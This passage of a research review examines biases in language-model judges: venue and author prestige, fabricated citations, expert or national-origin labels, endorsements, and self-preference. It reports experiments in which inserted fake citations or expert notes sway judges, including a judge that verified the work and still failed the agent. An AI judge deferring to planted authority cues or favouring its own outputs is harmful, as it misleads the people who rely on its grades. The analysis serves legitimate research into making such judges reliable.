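To find out which cues matter most, the EMNLP researchers ran a pilot with three small models on five of the topics. Each model saw ten entries with the same title and abstract but ten different records. A regression then estimated how each cue affected the odds that the model would choose an entry. A cue's weight is the average of its share of the regression coefficients and its share of the regression's explanatory power:

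| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue prestige | 0.353 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| Citation count | 0.137 |
| Affiliation | 0.031 |

The researchers call venue the dominant signal. They write that this result negates the common assumption that institutional prestige drives the bias, and cite Howell and colleagues for that assumption. But the two h-index measures describe the same authors, and their combined weight is 0.479, more than venue's. When the researchers added a third measure of the authors' standing, the three had a combined coefficient of 0.317, compared with 0.199 for venue.

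The low weight for affiliation is consistent with the university effects found in paper review, because the pilot's models saw the affiliation next to the venue, the citations and the authors' h-indices, while in most of the review audits the university was the main clue to the author's standing. When citation counts are available, affiliation adds little, even for a judge that would otherwise use it. The pilot also tested only small versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, and small models may recognise fewer universities.

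Venue prestige was the strongest cue, but its effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of being chosen by about 24% (*e* to the power 0.216). The regression's measure of fit was only 0.033, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Since the ten entries differed only in their records, most of the variation in the models' choices probably came from the order of the list or from chance.

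*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that journal prestige carried 5.7 times as much weight as affiliation in models' ratings of candidates. That ratio depends on the journals and institutions compared, and the experiment compared *Nature* with a peripheral open-access journal. Publishing in *Nature* raised a candidate's score by 1.7 points at MIT and by 2.1 points at a less prestigious university. The larger gain could mean that models give more credit for a *Nature* paper there, but MIT candidates were already near 8 points and had less room to rise.

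A venue can also indicate what a paper is about. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of papers with equivalent content and different venues, and asked which to recommend as seminar reading. The models chose papers labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19% when it was computer vision. In the sentiment analysis example, moving the NAACL label to another paper changes that paper's apparent prestige and also marks it as work on language, which the question asks about. Some of the flips may therefore reflect relevance.

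Khan and colleagues also replaced venue names with each venue's h5-index, which is the h-index of its papers from the past five years. The models consistently preferred higher values, so a number unrelated to a paper's topic can also influence their recommendations. Venue prestige may matter less in other tasks, since AuthorityBench, which tests models that grade answers, found no effect from it.

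### Instructions to ignore prestige

The EMNLP researchers tested two instructions as remedies. The mild one told the model to judge technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and to disregard the authors' fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one, headed "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", told it to ignore all prestige signals, including venues, and evaluate only the abstract. The strong instruction lowered the flip rate after a swap from 44.2% to 31.4%. The mild one lowered it to 41.9%, not a significant change.

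The averages hide large differences between models. The last column below is an approximation calculated from each model's overall flip rate and its rates under the other two prompts.

| Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Mild instruction (%) | Strong instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2 | 26.0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6 | 32.0 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.8 | 32.4 | 22 |
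| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49.0 | 42.5 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.6 | 53.6 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0 | 54.8 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 65.2 | 51 |

Most of the improvement came from the small open models, whose flip rate fell by about 17 points on average under the strong instruction. The three frontier models improved by about 5 points, and GPT-5.4 by only about 1, or roughly three of its 250 recommendations. The frontier models may have had less bias to remove, or chance may account for many of their remaining flips.

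The mild instruction raised the flip rate of the three frontier models by 3.9 points on average. The researchers call this a backfire and report a p-value of 0.02 for the three models together, but the increase was not significant for any one model. The evidence is suggestive at best, since each prompt ran only once. The mild instruction also leaves out venues, the cue with the largest weight in the pilot, so a model told to disregard h-indices and citations could rely more on the venue. Because the two instructions differ in both emphasis and the cues they name, the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

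Neither instruction changed the flip rate much when records were inflated. It was 21.8% with the ordinary prompt and 21.0% with the strong instruction. The researchers conclude that prompting helps models resist swapped records but not inflated ones. The result would be the same if most of the flips after inflation were random, because telling a model to ignore prestige wouldn't make it more consistent.

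Other experiments give little reason to rely on general instructions. Khan and colleagues had models choose between news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source hardly changed their choices, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dessai told his three models to ignore any answer key shown in an image. They still chose the competing answer 24.9% of the time when it appeared under an official answer-key heading, 19.5 percentage points more than under a neutral heading. He didn't test the models without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

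More specific wording can work better. Song and colleagues tested two prompts on five models choosing between products whose descriptions gave no price. Telling a model that the website had no relation to the price changed its preference for the favoured site by at most 1.3 points. Telling it that the other site was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7.4 to 22.5 points. To do the same for papers, the person writing the prompt would have to praise little-known venues, and false praise would replace one bias with another.

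A better remedy is to give the model the missing information. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, the preference fell by 2.8 to 28.3 points. This fits the noisy-reading account, in which a judge relies less on a cue when it has more of the information it needs. The EMNLP researchers suggest that models might show less bias if given full papers instead of abstracts, but they didn't test this.

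A search service can also hide the cue. Song and colleagues removed web addresses and site names from the results, and the models' preferences weakened in every case. Putting them back raised the preference score of favoured sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. The web address accounted for most of this effect in nine of eleven models, so hiding only the site names in the text would achieve little. The EMNLP audit did not include a condition without records, which would have provided a blind baseline and tested the simplest remedy.

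Developers could also try to reduce bias through training. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the one that better met a request. When an invented website supplied the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that site 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. Training on pairs in which Amazon and a rival supplied the better product equally often reduced an existing preference for Amazon from between 54% and 63% to close to 50%. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of balanced training with publication venues.

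### Stated reasons and actual choices

The recommendation audit also searched the models' justifications for references to authority, such as "highly cited" or "well-known". These appeared in 31.6% of justifications with the ordinary prompt and 7.6% with the strong instruction, a drop of 24.0 points, or about three quarters. Flips after a swap fell by only 12.9 points, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much the instruction changed the models' choices.

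Part of this gap comes from the instructions about what to write. The strong one was to justify the choice exclusively by the research content in the abstract, so fewer mentions of citations show that the models followed it. Random variation also keeps the flip rate above zero, but mentions can disappear entirely. If chance alone changed 20% of recommendations, the flips due to the records would have fallen from about 24% to 11%, a little more than half. That is still less than the fall in mentions, but the gap would be narrower than in the raw figures.

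The mentions were also a poor guide to which cues mattered. Across all three prompts, citation counts made up 38.3% of mentions and words such as "impactful" made up 27.7%, while venue, h-index and institution each made up less than 3%. The models almost never named the venue, although it had the largest single weight in the pilot. How often a model mentioned authority also didn't reliably indicate how often its recommendations flipped. Claude referred to authority about twice as often as GPT-5.4, but their flip rates after a swap differed by only 2.4 points.

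Experiments with other cues also found that models didn't mention the cue when explaining their choices. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six model judges choose between two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points towards the newer label, but its explanations never mentioned the date. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labelling an answer as an expert's shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, and the explanations again omitted the cue.

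A judge may mention a cue and still rely on it. When Marioriyad and colleagues used factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. An auditor can therefore read a model's reasons to find cues worth testing, but has to change a cue and compare the choices to find out whether it affects them.

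## Invented citations and claimed expertise in graded answers

The recommendation audit changed records that described the papers. In a graded answer, a citation is part of the text, so whoever wrote the answer can invent one.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of people and models as judges, used invented citations as a cue. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these citations could disrupt the models' judgements, and uses the same method in its own test. The six judges in that test, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, but the results show why a flip rate needs a control for chance.

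Each judge chose the better of two answers to each of 150 questions. GPT-4-Turbo then invented a book reference, a quotation from a famous person or a web address. The researchers inserted it into one of the answers, and the judge chose again. Their measure is the robustness rate:

robustness rate = verdicts that stay the same after the change ÷ all verdicts.

They also measured a consistency rate by having the judges repeat their choices with nothing changed. The last column below is calculated from the two before it and estimates how many extra verdicts changed because of the citation.

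| Model | Book (%) | Quotation (%) | Web address (%) | Average robustness (%) | Consistency (%) | Extra changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 62.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 90.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 92.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 78.5 | 74.5 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 79.6 | 88.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 91.5 | 5.0 |
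| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 1.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added, but it also changed 14.4% when nothing was added, so the citations may have had no effect on it. They clearly affected ChatGPT's verdicts. These estimates are rough because the consistency rates, which measure how often a verdict stayed the same with nothing added, come from a larger set of 439 pairs.

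The robustness rate also counts verdicts that moved away from the cited answer, so it can't show that the judges favored citations. Web addresses caused the fewest changes in all six models. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the addresses are short and familiar. Book citations and quotations also add more text to an answer than web addresses do, and the judges may have reacted partly to the extra text.

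### Current judges and wrong answers with citations

Newer models still choose wrong answers that come with fake citations. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to catch common misconceptions, and paired a correct answer with a wrong one for each. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the wrong answers to include invented citations and academic jargon. One rewritten answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%.

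Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 78.8% of pairs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, which is about chance.

Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the original answers, so we can't attribute all the errors to the citations. They write that the correct answers stayed plain, but they explain in the appendix that Llama rewrote those too, in a more casual style. One rewritten answer ends with "not totally sure though". A judge might reject such an answer for its wording, regardless of what the other answer cites.

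A second test in the same paper helps separate the two. Its wrong answers were worded confidently and its correct ones hesitantly, but neither had citations. The three judges chose correctly in 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of pairs. These questions also come from TruthfulQA, so if the two sets are about equally hard, citations and jargon lowered accuracy by about 20 points each for Claude and gpt-oss and about 42 for Gemma. It is unknown how much of this drop is due to the citations and how much to the jargon.

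### AuthorityBench

In that test, the answer with the citation is always wrong, so a judge that trusts citations will do badly. But the test doesn't measure how the same judge treats a correct answer with a citation. AuthorityBench, introduced in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), covers both cases. Its task is closer to fact-checking than to grading, because the model responds to a single claim instead of comparing answers.

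The benchmark has 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appears once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, which makes 220,564 prompts. Each also appears without a citation as a baseline. Three small models received all the prompts, and four larger models received a balanced sample of 15,000. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, graded every reply. The table gives results for the sample.

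| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation (%) | Change from no citation (points) | Errors on false claims with no citation (%) | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8 | +22.3 | 39.9 | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3 | +19.6 | 21.0 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | +15.0 | 17.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7 | +10.2 | 11.2 | More errors |
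| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6 | +3.8 | 21.5 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1 | +3.7 | 42.2 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3 | +3.2 | 19.4 | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues write that a true claim with a fabricated citation produced the most errors in every model. But in their own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims, even without a citation.

### Suspicion or deference

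Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones when the claims had a citation. This suggests that a citation made them more suspicious of the claim, since a model that defers to citations would accept more claims and show the opposite pattern.

Claude's figures illustrate this. If every error is a wrong verdict and half of the claims are true, then

share of claims accepted = ½ × (100% − errors on true claims) + ½ × errors on false claims.

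Without a citation, Claude rejected 32.1% of true claims and accepted 17.0% of false ones, which means it accepted about 42% of claims overall. With a fabricated citation, it rejected 47.1% of true claims and accepted 10.5% of false ones, so it would have accepted only about 32% overall.

This calculation assumes that the 6.5-point fall is measured from false claims without a citation. The researchers sometimes measure from the average over all claims without a citation instead, and if they did so here, Claude's improvement on false claims would disappear. The first baseline is more likely, because the second would mean that fabricated citations lowered Gemma 3 4B's overall error rate, whereas the paper reports that citations raised it in every model.

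Suspicion doesn't explain the other four models' results. Phi-4 and the two Gemma models made more errors on both true and false claims, as if the citation distracted them. FalseCite, an earlier benchmark that Khurana and colleagues describe, contained only false claims, and the three models tested on it made more errors when a claim came with a fake citation. Without true claims for comparison, that result could reflect either deference or distraction.

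The interpretation also depends on what the grader counted as an error. The grader, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and details of its citation, then gave a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply contained a hallucination (false or invented content). Suppose a model correctly says that a claim is true, but adds that "Okafor (2014)" proved it, and no such paper exists. The paper doesn't include the grader's instructions, so it is unclear whether this reply would count as an error. Two researchers checked 1,500 replies and agreed on 90.7% of them, but that doesn't show how the grader would treat such a reply.

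If the grader penalised replies for repeating fake sources, it would count some correct verdicts on true claims as errors. This would not lower errors on false claims, because a reply that accepts a false claim is already an error, and a reply that rejects one has little reason to present the source as genuine. The fall in errors on false claims is therefore better evidence of suspicion than the rise on true claims, which may be partly due to the grading.

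Real citations raised GPT 5.4 mini's errors on true claims by 15.6 points and fabricated ones raised them by 19.6, so a penalty for non-existent sources would explain only about 4 of the 19.6 points. But the grader might also have penalised real sources that were irrelevant to the claim, and AuthorityBench contains many of these. Half of its citations come from a different field than the claim, and the real citations attached to general knowledge claims all come from the science, medicine and law collections.

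Error rates on true general knowledge claims with fabricated citations reached 78% for Llama, 77% for Claude and 69% for GPT 5.4 mini. A citation from an unrelated field, such as a medical journal cited for a claim about a film, is a good reason for suspicion. But mismatched fields can't fully explain the errors, because Claude made almost as many when the citation came from the claim's own field.

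The prestige of the cited venue had little effect. Error rates differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points across four tiers of journals and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. In the recommendation pilot, where the venue was a fact about the paper being recommended, it had the largest single weight. Here the venue belongs to a source cited beside a claim, and the model may be able to check that claim from memory. Prestige would also make little difference to a model that treats any citation as suspect.

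The citation's position and wording mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to" and the source was the worst or second-worst format in five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year caused the fewest errors in six of them.

### Labels that name a source

A label can also credit the whole answer to someone. *The Silent Judge* credited one answer in each pair to a human expert and the other to an unknown source, then swapped the labels. This produced the 18-point shift in GPT-4o's choices. With "human author" in place of "human expert", the shift was 7 points. Both figures come from 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

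The researchers tested the expert label only on GPT-4o and reported no significance test. They also gave no results for answers without labels, so part of the effect may come from the "unknown source" label making an answer look worse. In pairs of short stories, crediting one story to a person and the other to a language model moved 16 of GPT-4o's choices and 22 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's towards the story credited to a person.

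A label can also change the argument a judge predicts a text will contain. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, once with no source and once under each of nine labels, such as "a person", "a person from China" and the names of the four models.

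Average agreement was above 90% when no source was shown. Crediting the statements to a person from China lowered it in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, where it fell by 6.2 points on average. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Grok 2.

One case suggests a reason for the drop. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have rated whether the statement suited its supposed author rather than the argument itself. On the war in Gaza, the Chinese label slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement, so a developer can't correct for a source label by subtracting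 a fixed amount. None of the labels indicated expertise, and because the ratings measure agreement on disputed topics, they can't show whether the labels made the judgements less accurate.

### Endorsements from students and specialists

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the expertise of a person endorsing an answer. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added one line saying that this person thinks the answer is, for example, B. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but they were still choosing among options that someone else had written.

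The clearest results come from a small DeepSeek-R1 model, which answered 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly with no endorsement. The table shows how much each endorsement changed that figure.

| Endorser | Endorses the correct answer (points) | Endorses a wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
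| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The model followed the physician far more than the students. A correct tip from a first-year student even lowered its accuracy, and a wrong tip from the same student didn't raise it. The model may have avoided answers the student liked, but that alone would have made the wrong tip helpful, so the extra line may also have disrupted the model.

Following the physician isn't foolish for a model that gets only about half of the questions right. If the physician is correct with probability *q*, the endorsement changes the model's accuracy by

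38.1*q* − 35.6(1 − *q*) points,

which is positive whenever *q* is above about 48%. A physician who was right 90% of the time would raise the model's accuracy from 54% to about 85%. This is the noisy-reading account again: someone who can't work out the answer should listen to someone who probably can. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong endorsements, so it can't show whether the model trusts real physicians too much.

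Other results in the paper are harder to interpret. On the mathematics questions, which have five options, no model scored above 37% without an endorsement, and some scored near the 20% expected from guessing. Qwen 2.5 14B improved by 18.5 points when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which normally work through a problem before answering, are as susceptible as others. But the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters without having the model write anything, so the reasoning models apparently could not reason first.

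### Experts who contradict the evidence

A judge that has checked the work itself should rely less on an expert's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judges that can run code, search files and query databases. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving customer records into a database, and automatic checks determined the correct verdict.

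Each judge assessed the work three times, and its verdict was the majority result. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, and the judge assessed it three more times. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct changed after the note was added. Some of these might have changed without the note, because the majority result can differ from one round to the next.

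In a more detailed test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note had the most influence when it came from a domain expert and the least when it came from another model judge. But a note that named a source without stating a conclusion had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. A university's name on a paper, by contrast, can have an effect without an accompanying claim.

The two Claude judges usually did check the work. A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the two Claude judges, compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original assessment. The panel attributed 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful changes to deference, meaning that the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then gave the expert's verdict instead. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records were in place and still failed the agent.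 Because the judge already had the evidence it needed, the noisy-reading account can explain this only if we suppose that the expert had noticed something the judge had missed.

The expert's note always contradicted the judge, so it was correct whenever the judge was wrong. With Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and fixed 30% of wrong ones. Adding a line that warned the judge not to defer to earlier reviews lowered these figures to 5% and 12%.

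Whether that line is worth adding depends on how often the judge is right to begin with. If a share *a* of its verdicts are correct, the line saves 13 points of accuracy on those and loses 18 points on the rest. It helps when

13*a* > 18(1 − *a*),

or when *a* is above about 58%. This applies only when the note always disagrees with the judge. A real reviewer would often agree with it, and would be right or wrong for reasons of their own.

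All these experiments attribute the expertise to the answer's author or to a third party. None tests a user who claims a credential when asking for the grade. The effect could be larger in that case, since models also tend to agree with their users.

### Self-debiasing

Yin and colleagues tested whether a judge can correct its own bias without further training. The judge first chooses an answer as usual. The same model then acts as a critic. It sees the question, both answers, the choice and a description of the bias to look for, but not the reasoning behind the choice. It reasons step by step and decides whether the bias affected the choice. The judge then reads this analysis and chooses again.

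They compared this with two alternatives. One is a warning about the bias in the original prompt. The other replaces the critic with RBD-8B, a model that other researchers trained to detect four different biases. These are the percentages of correct choices on the fake-citation pairs:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Warning | RBD-8B as critic | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
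| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 61.8 | 65.6 |

Self-debiasing helped against fake citations in all three models. Across seven kinds of bias, it improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by as much as 15 points. But the simple warning worked better against fake citations in every model, and it requires no extra model calls.

Claude made 106 errors with the ordinary prompt. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of them and introduced no new ones. The warning corrected 62 but, judging by the final score, turned about three correct choices into errors.

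The critic often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still found no bias. This is partly because its task was to judge whether bias had affected the choice, not whether the choice was correct. Its instructions were also to treat unclear cases as unbiased. One example question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The critic noted that the paper was fraudulent, then defended the wrong answer because it addressed the question more directly. The example is also an odd test of invented citations, because Wakefield's paper was real, though the journal later retracted it.

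Spotting a bias is therefore not enough to remove it. In the older tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified authority bias 84% of the time when asked to look for bias in a judging task. Yin and colleagues also tried a critic that looked for "any systematic bias" without a description of the type, and Claude's accuracy on the fake-citation pairs rose only to 80.8%. It returned to 84.4% when the critic was given a list of all seven biases, with no indication of which one applied.

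The test may overstate how well all of these remedies work. The answer with the citation is wrong in every pair, so a judge that always rejected citations would score 100%. The warning also comes close to describing how the researchers built the pairs. The judge is told that citations and jargon don't make an answer correct, and not to mark an answer down for sounding casual or unsure. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges becoming suspicious of citations instead of trusting them. That suspicion seems to be why three of the AuthorityBench models lost so much accuracy on true claims. It would also be a problem outside the test, where a genuine reference is often a good reason to believe an answer.

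A fairer test would attach the fake citation to the correct answer in half of the pairs. A judge that had learned to ignore citations would do equally well on both halves, while one that had learned to penalize them would do worse when the correct answer had the citation.

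## Model judges that grade their own answers

A model's writing style runs through its whole answer, so an editor can't simply delete it as they could an invented citation. That style can act as a cue when a model grades its own writing, such as when developers have it score its own answers, improve its own drafts, or supply feedback for its own training. If the judge favours its own writing, training on its scores could reinforce its existing habits.

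### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised every article. The researchers then showed each model an article with two unlabelled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. They asked in one prompt which summary it preferred, and in another which it had written. They claim only that a model can favour or pick out text it produced, not that it has any idea of itself.

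The scores below are the average probability that a model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition. Each score averages both orders of presentation, because swapping the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

| Model | Recognition: XSUM / CNN/DailyMail | Preference: XSUM / CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 / 0.747 | 0.705 / 0.912 |
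| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 / 0.481 | 0.582 / 0.431 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 / 0.505 | 0.511 / 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 after training on XSUM | 0.896 / 0.738 | 0.898 / 0.750 |
| GPT-3.5 after training on CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 / 0.959 | 0.787 / 0.970 |

GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries because they were better, and the researchers had no human ratings to check this. But they could compare GPT-4's scores with GPT-3.5's. If the two models judged quality the same way, the scores each gave its own summaries against the other's would add up to 1. The sums were more than 1, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary, and at least one of them must have been wrong.

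How well a model recognizes its own writing also depends on the kind of text. In an earlier experiment cited by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 picked out its own short fables less than half of the time and did worse than GPT-3.5.

The last two rows of the table show the results for GPT-3.5 after the researchers trained it on 500 articles to recognise its own summaries. Its preference for those summaries rose almost exactly as much as its recognition did, and both gains carried over to the other collection. Llama 2 changed less consistently. Across all the trained models, recognition and preference had a close to linear relationship. The researchers take this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but say their experiments can't fully establish it.

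The training may have simply taught GPT-3.5 to give the same answer to the recognition and preference questions, since both prompts show an article and two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". Panickssery and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary. After that training on CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.169 for recognition and 0.188 for preference on the same dataset. We would expect such scores if its own summaries were usually shorter and it kept picking the longer one whatever the question. Some of the trained models wrote only the characters "1" and "2" when asked for a summary.

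The results for individual articles suggest the same thing. After GPT-3.5 was trained on 500 XSUM articles, the correlation between its confidence that it had written an XSUM summary and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 to 0.74. Panickssery and colleagues write that the correlation didn't change meaningfully, but a rise of this size would make sense if the model had begun to treat authorship and preference as the same question. The trained models therefore add less support to the causal claim than the straight line suggests.

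### Familiar text

A judge could favour its own writing without recognising it as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that models favour text that is familiar to them, and that their own text is the most familiar.

They measure familiarity with perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a particular model. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text of *n* tokens,

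perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*),

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model found the text as hard to predict as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Models mostly write tokens that they consider likely, so their own text tends to have low perplexity.

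Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They had eight of those models judge the same pairs, and measured self-preference as

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people prefer the other).

For example, people might prefer the judge's own answer in ten pairs and the other answer in ten more. If the judge agrees with them in nine of the first ten and six of the second ten, its bias is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A judge that agrees equally often in both cases has a bias of 0.

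GPT-4 had the highest bias. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (42.5%). Its bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.52. Two smaller models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also had a clear bias, while three of the weakest models had slightly negative scores.

This formula can give a high score to a judge with no self-preference. For example, a judge might always identify the better answer, and its own answer might be better in 900 of 1,000 pairs. If human raters pick the worse answer one time in ten, they will prefer the judge's answer in 820 pairs, and the judge will agree with them in 810 of those, or 98.8%. They will prefer the other answer in 180 pairs, but they will be wrong in 90 of those, so the judge will agree with them in only 50%. The formula gives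 this judge a bias of 0.49, nearly as high as GPT-4's.

If the judge's answers were worse in 900 of the pairs, the same calculation would give −0.49. Errors in the human votes therefore raise the score for models that usually win and lower it for models that usually lose. GPT-4 won about 88% of its pairs, so these errors probably account for some of its 0.52.

The evidence on perplexity doesn't depend on the formula. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often judges and people picked the more familiar answer, meaning the one with lower perplexity. Most of the models they could test favoured familiar answers, and four of the six did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was similar, four of the six also picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so who had written the answer seemed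 to make no difference to these judges.

But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured familiar text more than people did, though Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' own answers. The experiment compared existing answers without rewriting any to change their perplexity, so familiar answers may also have differed in length or style.

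A model could identify its own text by how predictable it is, so familiarity and recognition may be the same thing described at different levels. The difference matters when judges grade other people's writing, because if they respond to familiarity, they will also favour any person or model whose prose resembles theirs.

### When the judge's own answer is better

The strongest models write many of the best answers, so a strong model that judges well should often prefer its own. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated this justified preference from harmful preference by using tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models and could call a tie.

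To count mistakes and correct choices, the researchers used only pairs with exactly one right answer. They calculated two figures for each judge:

justified share = times it picked its own right answer ÷ times it picked its own answer

harmful rate = times it picked its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer was wrong

A judge can have a high justified share and a high harmful rate at the same time. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs and wrong in the other five. If the judge picks its own answer in 94 of the 95 and in four of the five, its justified share is 94/98, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 4/5, or 80%.

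The largest judge from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 72 billion parameters, had a justified share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2% on the mathematics problems. On the multiple-choice questions, it had a justified share of 84.1% and a harmful rate of 73.5%. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges, but on these two tasks they were more likely to stand by their own answers when those answers were wrong.

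The 86.2% is based on little data. It averages seven percentages, one for each opponent, and five of them are exactly 100%. Those five opponents were mostly weak models, which rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each 100% may come from only a few pairs. Against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the strongest opponents, the rates were 53.3% and 50.0%.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate on mathematics for all five judges they tested. The rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Models trained specifically for long reasoning had even lower rates, but they were different models from the original judges.

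A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring its own answers. A judge that gets a problem wrong probably misunderstands it, and the same misunderstanding could make it prefer a wrong answer by any author. A judge that picked at random between two answers would still choose its own wrong answer half of the time.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

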